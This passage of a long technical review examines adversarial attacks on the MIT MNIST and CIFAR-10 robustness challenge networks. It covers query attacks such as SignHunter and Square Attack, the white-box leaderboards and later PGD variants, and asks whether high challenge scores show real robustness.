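where the g's are the entries of the unknown gradient. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, and the sum is largest when every guess matches the sign of its gradient entry. The attacker can therefore test a whole block of guesses with one query. SignHunter reverses all the signs and keeps the reversal unless the loss falls. It then does the same with the first half of the pixels, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single pixels.

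The three-pixel classifier from the first section, whose score is 2a − 3b + c, can serve as an example. The attacker again starts from (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) with a limit of 0.3 and tries to push the score below zero. A lower score means a higher loss.

| Query | Signs tried for a, b, c | Altered image | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, +, + | (0.9, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.1 | Starting guess |
| 2 | −, −, − | (0.3, 0, 0.2) | 0.8 | Keep the reversal |
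| 3 | +, +, − | (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | Keep the reversal of a and b |
| 4 | +, +, + | (0.9, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.1 | Undo the reversal of c |
| 5 | −, +, − | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.7 | The classifier outputs "3" |

In the second query, b stops at 0 because a pixel can't be darker than black. The fifth query reaches the same image as FGSM, which needed the weights to find it.

A full pass takes about 2n queries, roughly 1,570 on MNIST and 6,140 on CIFAR-10. If it ends without success, SignHunter starts another from the altered image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that after a full pass SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM, as long as the approximation above holds. Testing the pixels one by one would need only n + 1 queries, but testing large blocks often gets enough signs right for the attack to succeed long before the pass ends. On three undefended networks, getting the signs of the largest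 30% of gradient entries right was enough to fool the network about 70% of the time.

The researchers ran SignHunter on both secret networks after the release but treated them as black boxes. They limited it to 5,000 queries per image to match the organisers' strongest white-box seed entry on MNIST, which ran 100 steps of PGD from 50 starting points.

SignHunter cut accuracy on MNIST to 91.47%, with an average of 233 queries per successful attack, and on CIFAR-10 to 47.16%, with an average of 569. It caused 129 more errors than the best transfer attack on MNIST and 1,623 more on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is only about 2.5 points short of the best white-box attack of the time, although 5,000 queries aren't enough for one full pass. After 511 queries, SignHunter is down to blocks of 12 pixel values, so most of its successes on CIFAR-10 came from fairly coarse guesses.

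Adversarial training made the search harder. SignHunter fooled the challenge's undefended MNIST network on all 1,000 test images, with an average of about 12 queries per image.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked a photograph classifier that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, a defence designed to resist transfer attacks. The defence did not protect the classifier against an attacker who could query it. The best of a series of transfer attacks had raised the error rate to 33.4%, while SignHunter raised it to 40.61% with 20 queries per image and to 90.75% with 1,000.

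### Square Attack: random search

SignHunter still relies on the gradient, even though it never computes it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack makes random changes and keeps those that help:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly lighter or darker by the full limit.
2. Pick a random square in the image and set all its pixels to the highest or the lowest value that the limit allows. In a colour image, choose high or low separately for each colour.
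3. Query the model. If the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller according to a fixed schedule, until the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

On MNIST the first squares are 25 pixels wide, almost the width of the image, and the last are 2 pixels wide. Squares suit an attack on convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches, because a square covers the largest number of whole patches for a given number of changed pixels. In a test on an undefended photograph classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

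Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the MIT group's MNIST network to 88.25%, causing 25 fewer errors than the best white-box entry. It ranked second on the organisers' white-box leaderboard at the time, although it didn't use the weights. It caused 137 more errors than their own PGD attack with 50 restarts, which did use them. One reason may be that gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack, because it doesn't use gradients. That also makes it a useful check on other attacks, and AutoAttack, a later standard set of attacks, includes it.

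The attack used billions of queries, though. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per run and repeated the attack up to 50 times on each image until it succeeded, for up to a million queries per image. It failed every time on 8,825 images, which alone took nearly nine billion queries. A real attacker sending that many to someone else's server would probably be noticed and would certainly have a large bill.

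### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The main black-box results look like one series of improvements, but the attackers had very different means:

| Dataset | Attack | What it needed from the target | Most queries per image | Accuracy | Share of known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AdvGAN | Nothing, under the rules | 0 | 92.76% | 56% |
| MNIST | SignHunter | Loss | 5,000 | 91.47% | 68% |
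| MNIST | Square Attack | Class scores | 1,000,000 | 88.25% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD on the public network | Nothing | 0 | 63.39% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | Loss | 5,000 | 47.16% | 94% |

Each accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the attacks had different access to the network, which matters a lot when judging which is better. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly put SignHunter at the top of a table of challenge entries, ahead of AdvGAN, but noted that the other attacks hadn't queried the network. AdvGAN's 92.76% may well be the more impressive result, since it was achieved without queries.

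SignHunter and Square Attack aren't directly comparable either, because Square Attack could use 200 times as many queries per image. Its lead of 322 images on MNIST therefore doesn't show that it searches better. Square Attack also has a setting for the initial size of its squares, which SignHunter lacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 80% of an MNIST image, but only 5% of a photograph in their main L-infinity tests. An attacker facing an unknown model would have to guess a good value or use more queries to find one.

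Average query counts can also mislead. SignHunter's average of 233 queries on MNIST covers only the successful attacks. It used all 5,000 of its queries on each of the 9,147 images it failed to break, so its average over all images was about 4,600.

Averaging queries over successes alone also makes an attack look less efficient when it breaks difficult images. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this when they compared Square Attack with SimBA, a query attack that tries small steps along a fixed set of directions, on a photograph classifier with an L2 limit. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and SimBA 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images that every attack in the comparison broke, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

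The AdvGAN paper also makes an unequal comparison. Against an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, black-box AdvGAN succeeded 12.2% of the time and FGSM 2.4%. But AdvGAN used a surrogate trained on a target model's outputs, while the FGSM examples came from another network without such feedback. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) went further by comparing its attack with the MNIST leaderboard, even though the attack did not keep to the perturbation limit of 0.3. The paper acknowledges that this was somewhat unfair.

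### Comparisons on equal terms

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran one fair comparison of query attacks on MNIST networks from Mądry's group. They gave four attacks 10,000 queries per image and an L2 limit of 2.5, although the networks had not been trained against L2-limited attacks. The networks kept 94.9% accuracy against SignHunter, 75.8% against SimBA and 32.4% against Bandits, which estimates the gradient using earlier estimates and neighbouring pixels. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%. White-box PGD with 100 restarts did worse than both Bandits and Square Attack, leaving accuracy at 36.0%.

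SignHunter did so badly because it changes every pixel by the same amount. Under this L2 limit, that amount is 2.5 divided by 28, or about 0.09, which is too little to push most pixels across the thresholds in the first layer. The other attacks could make larger changes to fewer pixels. SignHunter and Square Attack were much closer under an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel separately, so changing every pixel doesn't reduce how much each one can change. On three undefended photograph classifiers, with 10,000 queries per image, SignHunter failed on at most 1.0% of the images and Square Attack on at most 0.3%, though SignHunter needed about two to three times as many queries on average.

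A result at one perturbation limit and one attack budget can leave out a lot about how an attack performs, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaced single scores with curves. One kind of curve shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation limit grows, and another shows how it falls as the attack gets more steps or queries. If researchers had plotted SignHunter and Square Attack this way on the MIT networks, readers could compare them at 5,000 queries or any other number.

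More recent work has also become stricter about what a black-box attacker may know. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* describes query attackers by the number of queries and how much detail each answer contains, and treats transfer attackers as a separate threat. It still counts Square Attack among the best score-based methods. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who doesn't know the target's architecture, training data or list of labels. The MIT entrants had all three, as well as the training code. Adding queries to the paper's own transfer attack improved its results by 5.1%, and the paper concludes that attackers with queries have the easier task.

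Transfer attacks have no queries to count, so a fair test has to give every attack the same surrogate and target models. At least two benchmarks of transfer attacks came out in 2024, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) added a review and another benchmark.

Some newer attacks combine transfer and queries. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on strong defences, notes that query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks, and describes two combined methods, BASES and TREMBA. BASES attacks an ensemble of surrogates, as Tramèr did, and uses the target's outputs to adjust how much each surrogate counts. TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates, much like AdvGAN, and then uses queries to search among the changes the generator can produce.

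## How far did attacks get once the weights were public?

Once the weights were public, attacks cut the formerly secret MNIST network's accuracy to 88.00% and the formerly secret CIFAR-10 network's to 43.99%. Ordinary PGD caused most of the drop on the day each white-box leaderboard opened. Later entries fooled the MNIST network on 162 more images over nearly four years, and the CIFAR-10 network on 305 more over a little more than two years.

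### The two leaderboards

Madry and colleagues closed the MNIST board with these entries:

| Attack | Entrant | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 30 August 2021 | 88.00% |
| PCROS Attack | Chen Wan | 28 October 2020 | 88.04% |
| Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | Probably February 2020 | 88.06% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | 15 February 2020 | 88.13% |
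| Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 14 January 2020 | 88.25% |
| First-order adversary with quantized gradients | Zhuanghua Liu | 16 October 2019 | 88.32% |
| MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 28 August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Interval Attack | Shiqi Wang | 28 February 2019 | 88.42% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | Tianhang Zheng | 13 January 2019 | 88.56% |
| Interval Attack | Shiqi Wang | 6 January 2019 | 88.59% |
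| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 13 August 2018 | 88.79% |
| First-order attack on the score difference for the best target label | Samarth Gupta | 23 May 2018 | 88.85% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, cross-entropy loss | Seed entry | 6 November 2017 | 89.62% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, CW loss | Seed entry | 6 November 2017 | 89.71% |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy loss | Seed entry | 6 November 2017 | 92.52% |
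| PGD, 100 steps, CW loss | Seed entry | 6 November 2017 | 93.04% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy loss | Seed entry | 6 November 2017 | 96.36% |
| FGSM, CW loss | Seed entry | 6 November 2017 | 96.40% |

The board dates the 88.06% entry to 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year, so the year was more likely 2020. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reported first place with 88.36%, and *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) reported it with 88.13%. Neither could have ranked first if the 88.06% entry had been on the board since early 2019.

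Madry and colleagues had listed the six weakest CIFAR-10 results below by late August 2018. The other three come from the two papers just named, which report that each ranked first on the leaderboard at the time.

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Early 2020 | 43.99% |
| MultiTargeted | 2019 | 44.03% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 2019 | 44.51% |
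| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 21 August 2018 | 44.71% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts, cross-entropy loss | 24 August 2018 | 45.21% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy loss | 10 December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, CW loss | 10 December 2017 | 47.76% |
| FGSM, CW loss | 10 December 2017 | 54.92% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy loss | 10 December 2017 | 55.55% |

Much of the progress came from running the same attack more times. On MNIST, running PGD 50 times instead of once broke 290 more images, while all later entries added 162. On CIFAR-10, running it ten times instead of once broke 183 more, and everything after that added 122.

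### Attacking the images jointly

PGD treats every image as a separate problem. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, moved a batch of 100 to 200 images together. If L(x) is the loss at image x and M the number of images in the batch, one version of their update is

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\nabla L(x_i)+\frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\,\nabla L(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big)$$

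K is large when two images are similar, and c sets how much the batch affects the update. The first term in the square brackets adds the gradients of similar images, and the second pushes the images apart. When c = 0 or the batch has one image, the update is ordinary PGD.

In theory, the attack looks for the most damaging distribution of images, but the challenge scores each image separately, and the worst allowed change to one digit doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Moving the images together can therefore help only by steering the search away from places where PGD would get stuck. It did help on MNIST, where, with 200 steps and 50 restarts each, Zheng and colleagues' attack cut the secret network's accuracy to 88.79% and PGD cut it to 89.49%, a difference of 70 images. Their attack also concentrated its changes around the digit, while PGD scattered them over the whole picture.

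On CIFAR-10 the method barely improved on PGD. In a single run of 100 steps, it reduced accuracy to 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for PGD. Zheng and colleagues suspect that colour photographs are too varied for a sample of test images to represent their distribution.

### Looking at a region before taking a step

The gradient at a single point can lead PGD to a minor peak of the loss. In *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead computed a slope for a whole region. Their Interval Attack draws a small box around the current image and passes the box through the network layer by layer. This gives two parallel linear functions guaranteed to enclose the output for every image in the box. If the input is one pixel between 0 and 1 and the bounds are 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2. The attack follows such slopes for several steps, then runs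 PGD from the resulting image.

The size of the box is a compromise, because bounds on a large box are so loose that their slope can point the wrong way, while bounds on a tiny box give little more information than the ordinary gradient. The attack enlarges the box until the bounds can no longer rule out a wrong answer, but never beyond half the perturbation limit.

Wang and colleagues picked two images on which their Interval Attack succeeded and PGD failed, then ran each attack from 100,000 random starting points. PGD failed every time, and its final losses clustered tightly. The Interval Attack found more than 50,000 adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues had treated the same kind of clustering as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, so these two images are counterexamples. Because Wang and colleagues chose the images for this property, the result doesn't show how common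 such images are.

The paper's comparisons on two fully connected MNIST networks are more informative about that. With equal running time, the Interval Attack succeeded on 56.2% and 44.4% of images, and PGD on 39.2% and 34.4%. The gain was smaller on the challenge network. The paper reports 11.6% for the Interval Attack and 7.2% for PGD, but the board's seed entry had already reached 10.38% with 50 restarts.

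### Heading for the nearest boundary

PGD uses a fixed limit and makes the loss as large as it can. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looked for the smallest change that alters the label. At each step, their attack treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class. For an L-infinity limit, the distance is

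$$d=\frac{|z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{correct}}|}{\lVert\nabla z_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla z_{\text{correct}}\rVert_1}$$

where the z's are class scores and the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

For the three-pixel classifier from the first section, the gap between the scores is 2a − 3b + c, which is 1.1 at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). The absolute values of the weights add up to 6, so the boundary is 1.1 / 6 ≈ 0.183 away. Moving each pixel by that much in the direction that shrinks the gap gives (0.417, 0.383, 0.317), where the gap is zero. An attack can therefore change this image's classification at any limit above 0.183, but not below it. One run is enough to find this threshold, whereas PGD would need a new run for each limit.

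A deep network isn't linear, so the attack has to repeat the step. Each time, it projects both the current image and the original onto the estimated boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps it from drifting far from the original. Whenever it crosses the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and tries again from there.

The method has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the class scores by a constant does not change its result. The same multiplication can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish, which leaves PGD with no gradient to use. On the secret CIFAR-10 network, the attack reduced accuracy to 44.51%, with 20 fewer images classified correctly than under the Distributionally Adversarial Attack.

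### MultiTargeted: one wrong class at a time

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. PGD often pursues this goal with the margin loss, which is the CW loss without its cut-off. MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues introduced, replaces it with separate losses that each compare the correct class y with one wrong class t:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y \qquad\qquad L_t = z_t - z_y$$

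With ten classes there are nine such losses. The attack uses one for each restart and keeps any success.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. Suppose that the correct class is 0, the limit is 1, and a change of δ to the input gives

$$z_1-z_0 = 0.8\,\delta-1 \qquad\qquad z_2-z_0=-1.2\,\delta-1$$

At δ = 1 the first difference reaches only −0.2, so no allowed change produces class 1. At δ = −1 the second reaches +0.2, and the classifier outputs class 2. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. PGD climbs whichever side it starts on. From a random start, it has a 50% chance of ending at δ = 1, where the classifier is still right and the gradient points away from δ = −1. With two random starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

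MultiTargeted uses one restart to target class 1, which fails, and one to target class 2. The class 2 loss is a straight line, so PGD climbs it to δ = −1 from any starting point, and the attack always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues also show a harder case, in which the side of the V that leads to a successful attack is so narrow that ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time.

They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. MultiTargeted always found one. A well-defended network tends to leave few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is weakest on the kind of network the challenges use.

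The guarantee requires the class scores to be linear in the pixels throughout the allowed region, a box around the image, but not elsewhere. Each difference between two scores is then linear too and has no minor peaks, so gradient ascent within the box reaches the highest point from any start. The highest of the nine results is also the highest value of the margin loss, so nine runs are enough to find the worst allowed change. If the scores curve inside the region, a single-class loss can have minor peaks as well, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

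Samarth Gupta's May 2018 entry seems to have used a related idea, since its description mentions the score difference for an "optimally chosen target label".

### Why restarts helped on MNIST and a new loss on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with well-tuned PGD on both formerly secret networks, using the same number of gradient steps. MultiTargeted was slightly stronger on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. PGD was slightly stronger on MNIST, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

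To find out why, they collected the gradients of all the class scores at 100 random points within the limit around each of ten test images. In a perfectly linear region, these gradients would be the same everywhere. The gradients varied in only a few directions on CIFAR-10 networks, but in many on the challenge's MNIST network.

A comparison of three adversarially trained MNIST networks supports the explanation. Each attack had 180,000 gradient steps per image:

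| MNIST network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge's network | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| Gowal and colleagues' network of similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| Gowal and colleagues' much smaller network | 74.13% | 73.56% |

The smallest network was the most nearly linear of the three, and the only one on which MultiTargeted did better.

MNIST's perturbation limit is about ten times as large as CIFAR-10's, so the network's scores can curve more within it. The thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer probably matter too. Each random start lifts a different set of pixels above them, which gives PGD new gradients to follow. An attack that divides its restarts among nine target classes uses only a ninth of them on the class that could succeed. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted caught up and reached 88.45%.

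In a nearly linear region, most random starts lead to the same few places. The first restarts still helped on CIFAR-10, but Gowal and colleagues found that on the public adversarially trained network, MultiTargeted with a single restart per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. PGD had stopped improving because, for some images, almost no starting point led towards the only class the attack could reach.

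### Starting from different outputs

Tashiro and colleagues kept the PGD loss and changed the starting points. Before each restart, Output Diversified Initialization draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes a few gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores. PGD then starts from the resulting image, so one restart may begin with a higher score for "ship" and a lower score for "cat", and the next with a higher score for "frog".

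On a CIFAR-10 network that the researchers had trained themselves, the class scores at two ordinary random starts were 0.376 apart on average. Two diversifying steps raised the distance to 6.406. With 20 restarts on the secret CIFAR-10 network, the diversified starts lowered accuracy under attack from 46.03% to 44.32%, a difference of 171 images. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 90.31% to 90.06%, a difference of 25 images.

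Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger on CIFAR-10 because networks for that dataset are less linear. Gowal and colleagues' measurements indicate the opposite, as does one of Tashiro and colleagues' own. At ordinary random starts on their CIFAR-10 network, the loss gradients were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.900), as expected in a nearly linear region. Near-linearity also explains the gain better. When the scores are close to linear, the effects of random noise on 3,072 pixel values mostly cancel out, so all the starts give similar scores, whereas the effects of steps along a gradient don't cancel out.

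The weak baseline inflates the 171-image improvement. The baseline used the margin loss, which also did worse than cross-entropy on this network in the seed entries. PGD on the cross-entropy loss had already lowered accuracy to 45.21% with half as many restarts, and the 44.32% result is 89 images better than that.

### Secret and public networks

Both boards count only attacks on the secret networks, but several papers also report results on the public adversarially trained ones, and the two sets of results are close enough to confuse. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack left the public MNIST network with 88.7% accuracy and the secret one with 88.79%. That difference is about nine images, which is more than the gap between first and second place on the final board. AdvGAN's 88.93% was measured on the public MNIST network, so it doesn't belong in the white-box ranking, although it would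 be a respectable result there. Zheng and colleagues don't specify which CIFAR-10 network they used for the single-run comparison of 44.98% with 45.09%.

### Better ideas or more computing?

Gowal and colleagues got their best MNIST result, 88.21%, with well-tuned ordinary PGD. Their leaderboard entry, listed as MultiTargeted, reached 88.36%. It was a hybrid that alternated the nine single-class losses with the margin loss. Pure MultiTargeted scored 88.43%, one image short of the Interval Attack, and would not have taken first place.

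Tuned PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% by taking 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points, or up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image. The seed entry used 100 steps from each of 50 starting points, or up to 5,000 per image. Tuned PGD broke 141 more images with up to 360 times as many steps per image. An attack can stop as soon as it breaks an image, but the 8,821 images that never broke took nearly 16 billion gradient steps, which is more than 100 million for each of the 141 extra images.

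Tuning produced a good part of the gain without extra computation. Gowal and colleagues repeated the seed entry's 100 steps and 50 restarts with better settings and lowered the model's accuracy to 89.03%, fooling it on 59 more images. Going to 180,000 steps added 54, and the last tenfold increase added 28. They usually start tuning with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel to past gradients. In this starting setup, the step size falls tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They found the standard recipe, which uses sign steps of a fixed size, suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried.

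| Dataset | Attack | Most gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, seed entry | 5,000 | 89.62% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| MNIST | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 10,000 | 88.79% |
| MNIST | MultiTargeted with margin loss | 2,000,000 | 88.36% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |
| MNIST | Output Diversified Initialization, tuned | 1,050,000 | 88.13% |
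| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 restarts | 200 | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 200 | 45.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Output Diversified Initialization, untuned | 440 | 44.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted with margin loss | 200,000 | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Output Diversified Initialization, tuned | 3,200 | 43.99% |

On MNIST, rank mostly reflected computing power and tuning. Tuned PGD with half as many steps closed two thirds of the gap that Zheng and colleagues had reported between PGD and their own attack. Zheng's January 2019 entry gained another 23 images by merging runs of the same attack with different settings. If Gowal and colleagues had entered their tuned version of PGD, an attack from 2017, in August 2019, it would have led the leaderboard. Four later entries beat its 88.21%, but by at most 21 images.

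New attack methods mattered more on CIFAR-10. Tuning alone fooled the model on three more images, and raising the number of PGD steps from 200 to 180,000 fooled it on 67 more. Untuned Output Diversified Initialization beat the 180,000-step run with about one four-hundredth of the steps. The tuned version beat MultiTargeted by four images with less than a fiftieth of the computation, so the method's efficiency is a better argument for it than its rank.

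The best settings for one network may be poor for another. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) observed that no single loss is best on every model, so they switched between losses during a run. With 100 steps and no restarts, this beat PGD with any one of the losses on all 25 defended networks they tried. MultiTargeted has stayed in use as an extra check. On RobustBench, one CIFAR-10 defence has an accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% once MultiTargeted is added.

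## Did a high score mean that the model was robust?

A high score meant that known attacks usually failed if they kept the change to every pixel within the limit. On MNIST, the last white-box records are probably close to the network's true robust accuracy against such changes. The scores did not measure robustness to other kinds of change. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that changing four pixels, with no limit on the size of each change, was enough to fool the released challenge network on about half the digits, compared with nine pixels for an undefended network.

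"Robust" can mean that the attacks found nearly every failure within the limit on how much an attack could change an image, that this limit covers the changes that matter, or that the model also resists other kinds of change. The evidence is good for the first claim, mixed for the second and poor for the third.

### How the MNIST network resists small changes

All three claims depend on the three threshold filters in the network's first layer. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, read the approximate values off the secret network's weights. For a pixel with value x, the filters output

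$$0.6\max(0,x-0.3)\qquad 1.34\max(0,x-0.3)\qquad 0.86\max(0,x-0.7)$$

The largest allowed change affects black and white pixels very differently:

| Pixel | Value | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black background, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White stroke, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| White stroke | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

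An attacker can dim the strokes but can't draw new ones, because the filters still output zero for a black pixel after the attacker changes it by up to 0.3. The filters work because the digits are almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. Colour photographs have no such gap between dark and light, so this method doesn't work on CIFAR-10.

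The model learned the thresholds through adversarial training, without anyone specifying them. Mądry and colleagues then tried building the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

Tramèr and colleagues had more success with a cruder version. They rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an ordinary classifier, and a repeated FGSM attack caused at most 11.4% errors. But rounding destroys the gradient, so that attack may have been a weak test. Schott and colleagues attacked a rounding network with a wider range of methods and cut its accuracy to 64%, compared with 88% for the MIT network. They still describe the MIT network as not much better than simple rounding. The median change needed to fool each network was indeed the same, 0.34, but the MIT network was clearly more accurate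 at the challenge's limit.

### Did the attacks find nearly every failure within the limit?

PGD overstates robustness when it misses adversarial examples, but the thresholds don't cause this for black pixels. The gradient for a black pixel is close to zero, but so is the effect of any allowed change, so PGD loses nothing by leaving the pixel unchanged. Tramèr and Boneh describe the loss within the perturbation limit as flat but smooth, and think gradient attacks work well on it.

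Grey pixels are more of a problem. A pixel at 0.2 also has almost no gradient, but raising it to 0.5 switches on two filters. PGD can easily miss this change without many restarts, which helped it on this network.

A gradient-free attack can reveal this kind of masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example from an MNIST network defended with clean logit pairing. One run of PGD left the network with 62.4% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left it with 6.1%. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce accuracy to 4.1%.

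The MIT network shows no such collapse. Square Attack left it with 88.25% accuracy, within 25 images of the white-box record. Schott and colleagues checked this differently, by replacing the exact gradients in their attacks with estimates based on the network's outputs. An iterated gradient attack left the network with 90% accuracy when it used exact gradients and 89% when it used estimates.

This agreement is fairly strong evidence, since a search that never uses gradients should not fail for the same reasons as one that depends on them. It isn't conclusive, because both could miss the same rare adversarial examples. On TRADES, another adversarially trained MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 92.58%, from the 93.33% left by the best earlier white-box attack. In later tests that Andriushchenko and colleagues mention, Square Attack also beat the white-box attacks it was compared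 with on all nine MNIST networks. Gradient attacks seem to miss some adversarial examples on this dataset unless they have a huge number of restarts, as they did on the MIT network.

The gradient-free attack also has to be strong. On a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained with the MIT design and limit, an improved Boundary Attack left 98.5% accuracy, while PGD left 91.1%. If they had relied on the gradient-free result alone, they would have badly overestimated the network's robustness.

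### What formal verification would add

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower bound has to come from formal verification. A typical method calculates a guaranteed range for each class score over all allowed versions of the image. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the limit, known or unknown, can make the model misclassify the image.

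For the three-pixel classifier from the first section, the distance of 0.183 to the boundary is already a certificate, because no smaller change can alter the label. For a deep network, the guaranteed score ranges are usually wider than the range of scores the network can produce, as with the Interval Attack's bounds on a large box. Verification may therefore fail on an image that has no adversarial example.

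Suppose a method certifies 60 of 100 images and attacks break 12. Robust accuracy is then between 60% and 88%, because the other 28 images are undecided.

The paper that introduced the MIT networks contains no certificates, so it does not prove that either network's robust accuracy is above 0%. The record attacks show only that it is at most 88.00% for the MNIST network and 43.99% for the CIFAR-10 network. The true values are very unlikely to be near zero after so many failed attacks, but that conclusion rests on a judgement of the attackers' skill.

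Certification methods of the time were poorly suited to closing this gap. Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, noted that guarantees on MNIST typically covered changes of only 0.1, a third of the challenge's limit. The gap was also large for Schott and colleagues' MNIST classifier, even though its structure makes bounds easier to derive. Its estimated guarantee covered L2 changes of 0.69 on average, while the smallest successful changes they found had a median length of 2.3.

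### Was the largest change to one pixel the right limit?

The L-infinity limit stands in for what people can see, and critics soon argued that it does this badly. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit and asked whether an attack could still keep its changes inconspicuous. They used the elastic-net attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

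$$c\,f(x')+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as the score of a wrong class rises relative to that of the correct class, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin, called the "confidence". The other two terms penalise the L1 and squared L2 size of the change. The L1 penalty favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many, whereas an L-infinity limit encourages the opposite. With β = 0, the attack becomes an older L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner.

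Sharma and Chen ran it as a transfer attack. They computed adversarial versions of 1,000 random test digits on three undefended networks with the target's architecture, then tried them on the challenge's MNIST network. These are the results when any wrong label counted as a success, with distances averaged over the successful examples:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
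|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
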